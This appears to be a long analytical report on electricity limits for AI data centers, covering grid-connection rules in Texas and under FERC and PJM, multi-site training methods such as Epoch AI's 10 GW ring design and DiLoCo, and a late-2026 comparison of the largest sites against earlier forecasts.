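Field trials have been much smaller than the simulated site. Lu and Xu cite a test in Phoenix in which a cluster of 256 GPUs used 25% less power for three hours during peak demand and still met its service guarantees. A cluster that size draws well under a megawatt. They also cite the 96 MW Aurora AI Factory, a project of Nvidia, EPRI, PJM and the data center company Digital Realty, which followed changing limits from the grid operator in real time. These trials show that the control software works, but they are weaker evidence about a gigawatt training run, whose chips all have to slow down together.

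Larger users have been flexible for years, though mostly with less valuable work. Norris and colleagues report that Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, Taiwan and elsewhere. In Texas, more than 750 MW of computing demand, described as data mining, had registered to let the grid operator control it. One Bitcoin company there cut its demand by as much as 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from Bitcoin.

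An AI developer has less reason to accept such a payment. The 131 MW site that Newkirk and colleagues modeled would earn $240,000 an hour at market rents, or about $1,800 for every megawatt-hour it used. Wholesale electricity rarely costs that much, so the developer would usually rather keep running, even at very high power prices. It might still accept cuts to its grid power in exchange for an earlier connection, particularly if generators or batteries can keep the chips running. The flexible connection then mainly requires the developer to pay for a second source of power.

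### The Texas law

Texas made some flexibility compulsory for new users of 75 MW or more through Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025. The law also requires a developer to pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study, show that it controls the site, and disclose whether it has requested a connection for the same project elsewhere in the state. These rules are meant to reduce the queue of connection requests, but it still passed 400 GW.

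Large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the grid cut their demand during emergencies when other customers are losing power. The law also provides for a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large users to reduce demand before an emergency begins.

The compulsory cuts should be rare, because ERCOT seldom has to disconnect customers. But every large new customer has to accept them, so doing so does not move a developer up the queue. Whether a developer can connect faster by offering more flexibility depends on ERCOT's own procedures. According to Norris and colleagues, ERCOT introduced a procedure in 2022 that allowed it to assess users as flexible and potentially connect more megawatts.

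### The federal proceeding

Texas runs its own grid, largely outside federal control. The Energy Department sought common rules for most of the rest of the country. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to send FERC a proposal for speeding up large-load connections. According to the law firm White & Case, the department argued that FERC had authority over these connections. The claim was contentious because states had traditionally handled them.

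FERC acted region by region. After its December 2025 order on data centers next to power plants in PJM, it approved a proposal for "High Impact Large Loads" in January 2026. The proposal came from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains. In April, FERC (2026) cited both decisions as progress on the department's request. *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026) reported that by June FERC had also approved an SPP service that connects data centers quickly but can cut them off when the grid is strained.

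On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones. *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026) describes the orders. FERC's preliminary view was that the existing rules were unjust and unreasonable. It asked for faster studies, new services for flexible users, clearer terms for on-site and neighboring power plants, and protection for other customers if a data center never opens. It left retail service to the states and did not impose one national rule.

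The orders do not cover the Southeast or most of the West, where utilities run their own grids, although FERC kept the department's original request open for those regions. The regional estimates of Norris and colleagues add up to about 43 of the 76 GW for the six operators. The other 33 GW, including 6.5 GW in Texas, depends on other rules.

### PJM's terms

In January 2026, PJM's board decided that large users such as data centers must bring their own new capacity or accept cuts to their grid power at PJM's request, RTO Insider reported. PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a queue that would keep these users off the grid until there was enough capacity and transmission for them. The board's policy prompted both simulation studies of connect and manage.

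FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It found that cutting off users that lacked matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). About ten days earlier, it had frozen PJM's emergency auction to buy power for data centers (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*). PJM revised the purchase, which originally had a target of 6,800 MW. Analysts say it could be as small as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A drop of more than 90% suggests that much of the expected shortage came from data centers that might never be built.

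On November 16 PJM proposed a process called Fast Energization. It would study power plants and large users together and take one year instead of two, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Developers would have to post money and prove readiness earlier. Under the proposal, other large users could also get the interim and contract-demand services that FERC had ordered for data centers at power plants. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. The interim service could save more time than the shorter study, which would not make transformers or lines arrive sooner.

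Customers of that service would have to cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter. Missing one instruction would bring a 120-day suspension, which is longer than many training runs, and missing a second would end the service. A battery that could power a 1 GW site for those five minutes would need to hold only about 83 megawatt-hours, so it would be a cheap way to avoid losing the connection.

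PJM has reason to insist on control. On July 22, 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data centers in northern Virginia unexpectedly disconnected and switched to their own generators, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). Operators had to respond quickly to the surplus power and rising voltage. The disconnection endangered the grid, although a planned cut of the same size would have helped it on a hot afternoon. PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

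The other five operators filed proposals in the same week. Howland (2026) reported in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* that MISO, the Midwestern operator, had already proposed a 120-day study for users above 200 MW that pair with new generation in the same zone, usually a state. Gayed writes that four operators would also automatically cut power to flexible users when the wholesale price passed a set level: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England.

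If the price triggers work as he describes, they could matter more than any other term. Wholesale prices above $25 are common, so a data center in SPP might have to cut back for a large part of the year instead of the equivalent of 22 hours. For each megawatt-hour it gave up, it would lose about $1,800 of computing to free up $25 of electricity for the grid. Few developers would accept that without their own power plant, and a developer that had to build a plant anyway would gain much less from the flexible connection.

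## Training one model across several data centers

A grid that cannot supply 5 GW to one campus may still be able to supply a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. Multi-site training would let a developer combine that power for one run. This possibility led Riché to more than halve his estimate of a slowdown in 2024. It also explains why Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2030 was 5 GW for a single site but 45 GW for several. Companies have trained models this way, but the known examples used far less than a gigawatt.

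### How the sites stay in step

A model learns from its training data in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate a gradient, a proposed change to each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). They apply the change and move on to the next batch.

In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical. The exchange takes time, but the resulting model is essentially the same as if one site had processed every batch in full.

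The time lost depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives. Over long distances it depends mostly on cable length, since light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through optical fiber. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more fiber, but can do little to reduce latency except move the sites closer together.

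The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also divide each copy among many chips, most of which have to exchange data much more often than separate copies do. Nvidia's software for multi-site training keeps the most frequent of these exchanges inside each data center.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* presented a design for a 10 GW training run. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect data centers next to 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. With 2025 hardware, 10 GW would power about 3.7 million GPUs. They would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

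Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It assumed that the whole run would be pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages are easier to spread out. The calculation has four steps:

1. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites. But above the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch barely improves the gradient, so the extra computing is mostly wasted. Epoch AI put this size at 1.1 billion tokens.
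2. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens by 1.1 billion gives 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each.
3. A gradient for 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). A link of 6 petabits per second can send that in about 190 milliseconds.
4. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km, and the switches at each site add very little. The whole exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds.

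Each site passes data only to its two neighbors on the ring, and one trip around is enough to combine all the gradients. If every chip sat idle during the exchange, each batch would take just under 5% longer, and the run would last up to 105 days instead of 100. The real delay could be shorter, because chips can start sending one part of a gradient while they calculate the rest.

A link of 6 petabits per second would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the fiber and $120 million is for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and their server racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

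### What the design depends on

Epoch AI extrapolated the critical batch size from research suggesting that it grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 63 million. The table shows how a smaller batch would affect the 10 GW run if the chips waited through every exchange. The middle row uses DeepSeek's batch, scaled up by the same square-root rule.

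| Batch size | Number of batches | Time for each | Added by a 220-millisecond exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens (Epoch AI) | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | just under 5% |
| 730 million tokens (DeepSeek's, scaled up) | 2.7 million | 3.2 seconds | 7% |
| 63 million tokens (DeepSeek's, unchanged) | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | about 80% |

In the last case, no amount of bandwidth could keep the delay below 5%, because that would allow only 14 milliseconds for an exchange and the signal alone takes 24. That case is unlikely, though, because the imagined run has 135 times as much training data as DeepSeek's. The middle row is a fairer test, and its 7% delay would not change Epoch AI's conclusion.

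Chip failures could delay a run more than the distance between sites. All the sites wait for one another after every batch, so a fault at one can hold up the whole run. At the rate of interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 405B, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 seconds, or every ten batches. A single 10 GW campus would have the same problem, because it would have as many chips, but spreading the run across sites adds long cables that can also fail. Epoch AI allowed for resending corrupted data, which takes about a millisecond per exchange, but did not estimate the time lost to a cut cable or an outage at a whole site.

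The power supply is the weakest part of the design. The 23 plants have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total, so losing any one of them would leave the run short of 10 GW. Epoch AI thought these particular plants were unlikely to supply that much, but took their spare capacity as a sign that companies could find the power nearby.

Epoch AI estimated each plant's spare capacity by subtracting its average output in 2024 from its maximum. A plant that ran at full output for half the year and sat idle for the rest would count as having half its capacity to spare, even though it had none to spare while running. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produced only 2% of its maximum output that year, but it runs when local demand peaks, when a data center next door would also need power. Most of the 23 plants are in the area served by PJM, which was already short of firm capacity. The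 training run would therefore need new power plants or flexible connections.

Splitting the run makes flexible connections easier to accept. Each site takes a share of each batch in proportion to its computing power, so a site that has to cut its demand can take a smaller share while the others continue. If a 400 MW site shut down for a hot afternoon, the run would lose about 4% of its speed during those hours. A heat wave across the eastern United States would be harder to handle, because many sites might have to cut back at the same time.

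### Google, Nvidia and Microsoft

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites by dividing its chips into groups of 4,096, each holding a copy of the model, and using data parallelism between the groups, according to Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on *multicluster training*. It used the same method for Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects that there were two to four buildings, possibly all on one campus, and its central estimate of their power draw is 40 MW. A single data center could have supplied that much, so the run is weak evidence about whether Google was short of power.

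In 2025, Nvidia published a test in which it trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. Each data center first combined its own gradients, then exchanged the result with the other and distributed the average among its chips. The software split these transfers into small pieces and sent them while the chips kept calculating. Together, the two sites processed data at over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs in one place.

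Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between the sites, about twice what 1,000 km of fiber should take. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment along the way adds delay. If Epoch AI's ring also took twice as long as calculated, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, or 5% of the time for a batch. The test therefore supports the latency estimate, but it is less useful for judging a gigawatt run, because 3,072 GPUs would draw only about 5 MW at the 1,700 watts that an H100 needs with its overhead.

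Microsoft has built a permanent network that could carry a much larger run. In November 2025, Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* that its new Fairwater data center near Atlanta was connected to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 km away, and to older AI supercomputers. The Atlanta site had opened in October, according to TechInformed. The network uses 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some repurposed, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that the network is reserved for AI.

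Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, said in 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. That is one-fifteenth of the capacity of a single link in Epoch AI's design. Even if Microsoft could use all of it between two sites, a gradient for 72 trillion parameters would take almost 3 seconds to send, adding about 60% to each 4.8-second batch. A gradient for 2 trillion parameters would take 80 milliseconds. The network looks suitable for the large models of 2025, but Microsoft would have to expand it considerably for Epoch AI's run.

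Microsoft's network may also have cost far more than the one in Epoch AI's estimate. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Microsoft's network is much longer than Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring, so the two costs are not directly comparable. But even $10 billion would be only about 4% of the $240 billion that Epoch AI estimates for data centers and servers.

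The announcements describe the network's capabilities but do not establish that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a frontier model across Wisconsin and Atlanta. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft can distribute several kinds of AI work across the Fairwater sites, including pretraining and producing training data. The same fiber would also be useful for moving separate jobs to whichever site had room.

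### Exchanging updates less often

Sites that lack such fast links can exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches before contacting the others. The copies drift apart in the meantime. The sites then average how far each copy has moved from the version they all started with:

average difference = sum over all sites of (starting parameters − site's new parameters) ÷ number of sites

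They use this average like a gradient to update the shared version, and each site continues training from the updated version. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which would reduce the data they send by up to 500-fold.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern held for 23 sites, the factor would be about 1.8, and a 10 GW run would waste more than 4 GW of its computing. A company that could afford the data centers would do better to build a $410 million fiber network than to accept that loss.

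Later versions need even less bandwidth and seem to lose less quality. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and sends each number in 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) also lets each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program combines the updates that arrive within a short window, so a slow or broken group does not stop the others.

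They compared this with ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips. The table gives average scores on text and image tests:

| Model size | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

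The text scores are nearly equal, and the image scores are slightly lower at every size. But when the researchers trained the smallest model and its ordinary counterpart on 50 times as much data, the smallest model scored higher on both kinds of test. Quality fell slightly with 16 groups instead of eight, so the number of sites may still matter.

In a simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. The researchers also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism over the same distances, but they called the comparison "somewhat contrived"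 because a company planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth.

Decoupled DiLoCo could also help with chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, it kept 88% of the cluster's capacity doing useful work. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, compares this with 27% for ordinary data parallelism, a figure that assumes the system has to stop whenever a chip fails. The ordinary system reaches 58% if it can continue with fewer chips, as Google's newer ones can.

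The simulated chips fail more than five times as often as the GPUs in Meta's Llama run. At Meta's rate, Epoch AI's 3.7 million GPUs would fail about as often as 660,000 of the simulated chips. In the simulation of 600,000 chips, useful work is 69% with ordinary data parallelism and 94% with eight decoupled groups. A 10 GW run might therefore gain more from better handling of failures than it would lose to distance, and it might see that gain even with all its chips on one campus.

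The method also suits sites whose power supply varies. Douillard and colleagues tested what happened when extra groups of chips joined for part of a run, as they might if a data center had spare capacity at night. Adding one group to the usual four shortened training by 10%. With ordinary data parallelism, adding the same chips lengthened training by 7% because of the time spent bringing them up to date and communicating with them.

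The largest known trials of such methods are still small. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet using DiLoCo, had 10 billion parameters. At the end of 2025, the Covenant project was training a model with 72 billion. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the largest completed pretraining runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. It expected leading AI companies to keep using dedicated data centers, which are more efficient.

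### Saving energy across 100 sites

Every site usually sends its update to a central computer and waits for the slowest site to finish. Its chips still draw power while they wait. Mehboob, Zink and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this waste in *PowerScale*. They simulated 100 sites located 100 to 10,000 miles from the central computer, each able to use between 10% and 100% of its full power.

PowerScale puts sites into regional groups based on their distance and available power. Each group combines its own updates and sends the result to the center without waiting for the other groups. Groups also contact the center less often late in training, when the model is changing more slowly. On an image-recognition task, PowerScale used about a quarter of the energy of the usual arrangement and about 40% of the energy of PowerTrip, an earlier system that selects which sites take part. It finished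 in nearly the same time as PowerTrip.

PowerScale saved less on the only text task, where it used 61% as much energy as the usual arrangement and 87% as much as PowerTrip. Mehboob and colleagues did not test a large language model. The savings come from communication and waiting, while the calculations use about the same amount of energy. A site would still need a grid connection large enough to run its chips at full speed, so PowerScale could lower the electricity bill without allowing a larger run on the same connections.

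### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Pretraining is the hardest stage to spread out because all the sites have to apply the same updates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. The sites that produce the answers only have to receive recent copies of the model and send back its answers, not exchange gradients. The copies can be two to five versions out of date.

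In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes to producing the answers the model learns from. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way over the internet, using more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Epoch AI reports that producing answers used four times as much compute as updating the model. If a 10 GW run had the same ratio, only 2 GW of hardware would have to stay closely synchronized, and the other 8 GW could be wherever power was available.

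Synthetic data, text that a model generates for later training, is easier still to split across sites. Each site can generate its share without exchanging data with the others, then send the text when it is ready. As developers devote more of their computing to these two kinds of work, the power available at one site limits the whole run less.

It is uncertain how far this will go. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that people understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, at a single location.

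### Why companies still want one large campus

Epoch AI thinks companies will secure as much power as they can at one site and split a run only if they have to. A single site needs fewer long-distance links, and the company doesn't have to get permits and find skilled workers in many places. It could also run future training methods that need constant communication, which a spread-out cluster might not be able to do. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about 1 GW, and expects runs that use more than 10 GW to be split among larger and smaller sites. Some companies plan bigger single sites than this. The developer Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

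Utilities have reasons to prefer several smaller sites. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can more easily find new customers for 300 MW than for 5 GW. Even the highest-capacity alternating-current routes in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus supplied by the grid would probably need major new lines.

Before 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to extend large training runs from one site to several campuses, according to SemiAnalysis. In an interview about the limits of the American grid, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, predicted that spreading the work across data centers or regions "might be the only feasible way" to train some future models.

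OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a confirmed case. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that OpenAI needed more compute than was "available as part of one cluster", according to Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5*. Tootoonchian did not say whether power, buildings or chip supply limited the cluster's size. OpenAI released the model in early 2025, so it is not evidence about 2026. None of the accounts from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI described here identifies a 2026 frontier run that a developer split because one site lacked power.

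Splitting a run across data centers may not relieve a regional power shortage if the sites share a grid. Lockwood's notes quote an OpenAI paper that describes training jobs spread over "multiple datacenters in the same grid". Such sites can use separate substations and avoid an overloaded local line, but they still depend on the same region's power plants at peak demand.

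## What had been built by late 2026, set against the forecasts

By early November 2026, three AI data centers in the United States could each draw more than a gigawatt, counting cooling and other overhead, up from none a year earlier. The largest training run with a public power estimate was still about 150 MW, so the forecasts about sites are easier to check than those about runs.

### The largest sites

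The IT power figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, 2026. The last column applies Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility power to IT power, 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
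| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW |

The overview page of Epoch AI's database lists a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW of IT power. This appears to be the newer estimate, because the same page lists Abilene at 824 MW, which that site reached only on November 1, and Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, shows no increase for Colossus 2 up to November 6. If it is newer, Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle later in November.

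The next two sites, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (636 MW), were much smaller. Together, the 99 sites in the database had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Average power use at such sites is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site Epoch AI tracks, and should reach 2.263 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. No tracked site is due to reach the 5 GW that OpenAI asked the White House for in 2024.

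### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Companies seldom publish these figures, so Epoch AI works them out from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two main methods. The first uses the cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove:

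IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

The second method is more reliable but requires knowing which chips a site has. It multiplies the number of chips by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server's power, then adds 14% for networking and other equipment. SpaceX's stock market filing, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, put the site's first cluster at about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean the servers alone, and adding 14% gives its estimate of 239 MW.

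Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that means 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Mistakes can also be much larger. The analysts once estimated 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they mistook dry coolers for evaporative cooling towers.

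The dates are approximate too. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof. It had estimated that Abilene reached about 600 MW of facility power on April 1, 2026, but an Oracle post implied that only about half of that was running on April 22. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI then moved the 600 MW date to late May and the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

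As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, although it may have overlooked a large site outside the United States.

### Growth since 2024 and plans for 2028

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026, at Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had found that power at the leading sites doubled about once a year, so growth had sped up.

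Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, growing 3.3-fold a year compared with 2.3-fold for power. The ratio implies that the chips at the largest sites do about 43% more work per watt each year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for AI chips in general. The growth rate for computing is uncertain because it comes from only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

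If the power record kept doubling every ten months from its June 2026 level, it would soon pull away from the tracked plans:

| Date | Site | Planned IT power | Power on the ten-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | about 1,700 MW |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | about 3,400 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | about 4,100 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | about 4,600 MW |

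By May 2028 the largest planned site would have half the power that the trend implies, which puts it ten months behind. Developers still have some time to close the gap, because Epoch AI counts only projects under construction, and its *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites are going from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to get from land clearing to 946 MW, but to close the gap a developer would need to start soon on a site almost five times that size.

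In June 2026 Epoch AI expected growth in computing capacity to pause as well. It thought no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back to its trend. On October 30 it cut the projected capacity of Cedar Rapids from the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s to 2.3 million, about half of what the trend implies for November 2027. It made the cut after revising its guess about which chips the site would use, so the cut is not evidence of a power shortage.

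A slowdown in 2027 and 2028 would fit the forecasts of a power limit, but a shortage of money could also cause it. Epoch AI estimates that a data center, including its chips, costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a 4.6 GW site would cost about $175 billion, more than four times as much as New Carlisle had cost by October 2026.

### The forecasts so far

Two forecasts from late 2025 covered specific sites. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis report from around September 2025 that xAI had secured the power to deploy more than 1 GW at Colossus 2 that quarter. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026.

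The table compares these with the earlier forecasts that included a date. It omits Sam Altman's remark about needing an energy breakthrough because he gave no date or size.

| Forecast | What it said | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | In 2025, companies would lack the electricity to run all their chips | Microsoft said it had chips it could not plug in, but nobody has counted idle chips across the industry | Partly right |
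| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Someone would build a 1 GW data center, but probably not in 2025 | New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power around March 2026 | Right |
| Riché, April 2024 | A 2.5 GW site would take years, perhaps four | The largest plan is for 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028 | Too early to judge, but on course |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A 1 GW cluster equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 | Colossus 2 and Abilene have both | Right about the hardware |
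| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A 10 GW cluster in 2028 | The largest plan is about a quarter of that | Too early to judge, but looks far too high |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | One campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Three have passed 1 GW | Low end reached early, high end too early to judge |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 30 GW for American AI in 2030 | Probably around 20 GW already | Looks too low |
| Dominguez, 2024 | A 5 GW data center was impossible in the time needed | No tracked site is due to reach 5 GW by mid-2028 | Too early to judge |
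| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | 9 GW for the leading cluster in June 2030 | The largest sites are ahead of the yearly doubling this needs | Too early to judge |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | The largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030 | The largest known run drew about 150 MW | Too early to judge |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Power for over 1 GW at Colossus 2 within the quarter | It passed 1 GW of facility power around June 2026 | More than half a year late |
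| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Five sites above 1 GW of facility power in 2026 | Three by early November | Two short, with less than two months left |

Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner forecast the first gigawatt sites well. Aschenbrenner was also about right on cost: he expected tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at $36 billion and Abilene at $31 billion. But he was describing clusters for training a single model, and nobody is known to have used a whole gigawatt site for that.

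The latest forecasts were a little too optimistic. Abilene's last two buildings opened four months after Epoch AI expected, and Colossus 2 was later still. Part of the shortfall against Epoch AI's forecast may come from a change of definition, because in April 2026 Epoch AI stopped counting several buildings as part of Meta's Prometheus.

None of the forecasts of a limit for 2028 or 2030 has failed yet. Developers have shown that they can power a gigawatt site in 2026, but the stall was predicted at a few gigawatts, toward the end of the decade.

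### Thirty gigawatts, twice

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that American AI would have 30 GW in 2030. In January 2026 it estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. In August 2025 EPRI, working with Epoch AI, put American AI capacity at about 5 GW. The figures differ because they measure different things.

The January 2026 figure is for the whole world. If half of it was in the United States, the share EPRI assumed, American AI had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. That is still three times EPRI's figure, but timing probably explains much of the difference. EPRI started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025. If that was the level at the start of the year and capacity then doubled, it would have reached 20 GW by the end.

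The two estimates may also differ in how they count new chips. Epoch AI's total is based on sales, so it includes chips that had left the factory but were not yet running.

By any of these counts, American AI power capacity is growing faster than the 2024 projection required. Growth from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 would mean about 6 GW at the end of 2025 and 9 GW a year later. Epoch AI's 99 sites had 20.4 GW of facility power in late 2026. If they held 46% of the world's AI power, as they did of its computing capacity, the world total was about 44 GW. If half of that was American, the US had about 22 GW. Given the wide range for coverage, the American figure could be anywhere from 13 to 34 GW, but even the low end is above the 9 GW required by the end of 2026.

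The 2024 projection was low mainly because Epoch AI had assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities were forecasting. Epoch AI also expected the leading developer to put 26% of American AI capacity into a single run, which would be almost 6 GW in late 2026, or about 40 times the largest known run. So far, AI computing has remained far more spread out than that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, published in May 2026, the leading AI developers were still using a minority of AI compute.

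### Does power bind now?

Epoch AI had named power as the likely first limit, but in December 2025 its *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that people were exaggerating the problem. The paper predicts that power shortages will delay construction by months, not years. It argues that America's electricity supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, not because the country couldn't build more. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices barely changed over the last 20 years, as one would expect if supply was keeping up with demand. And since chips cost about ten times as much as power, power would still cost much less than the chips even if its price tripled.

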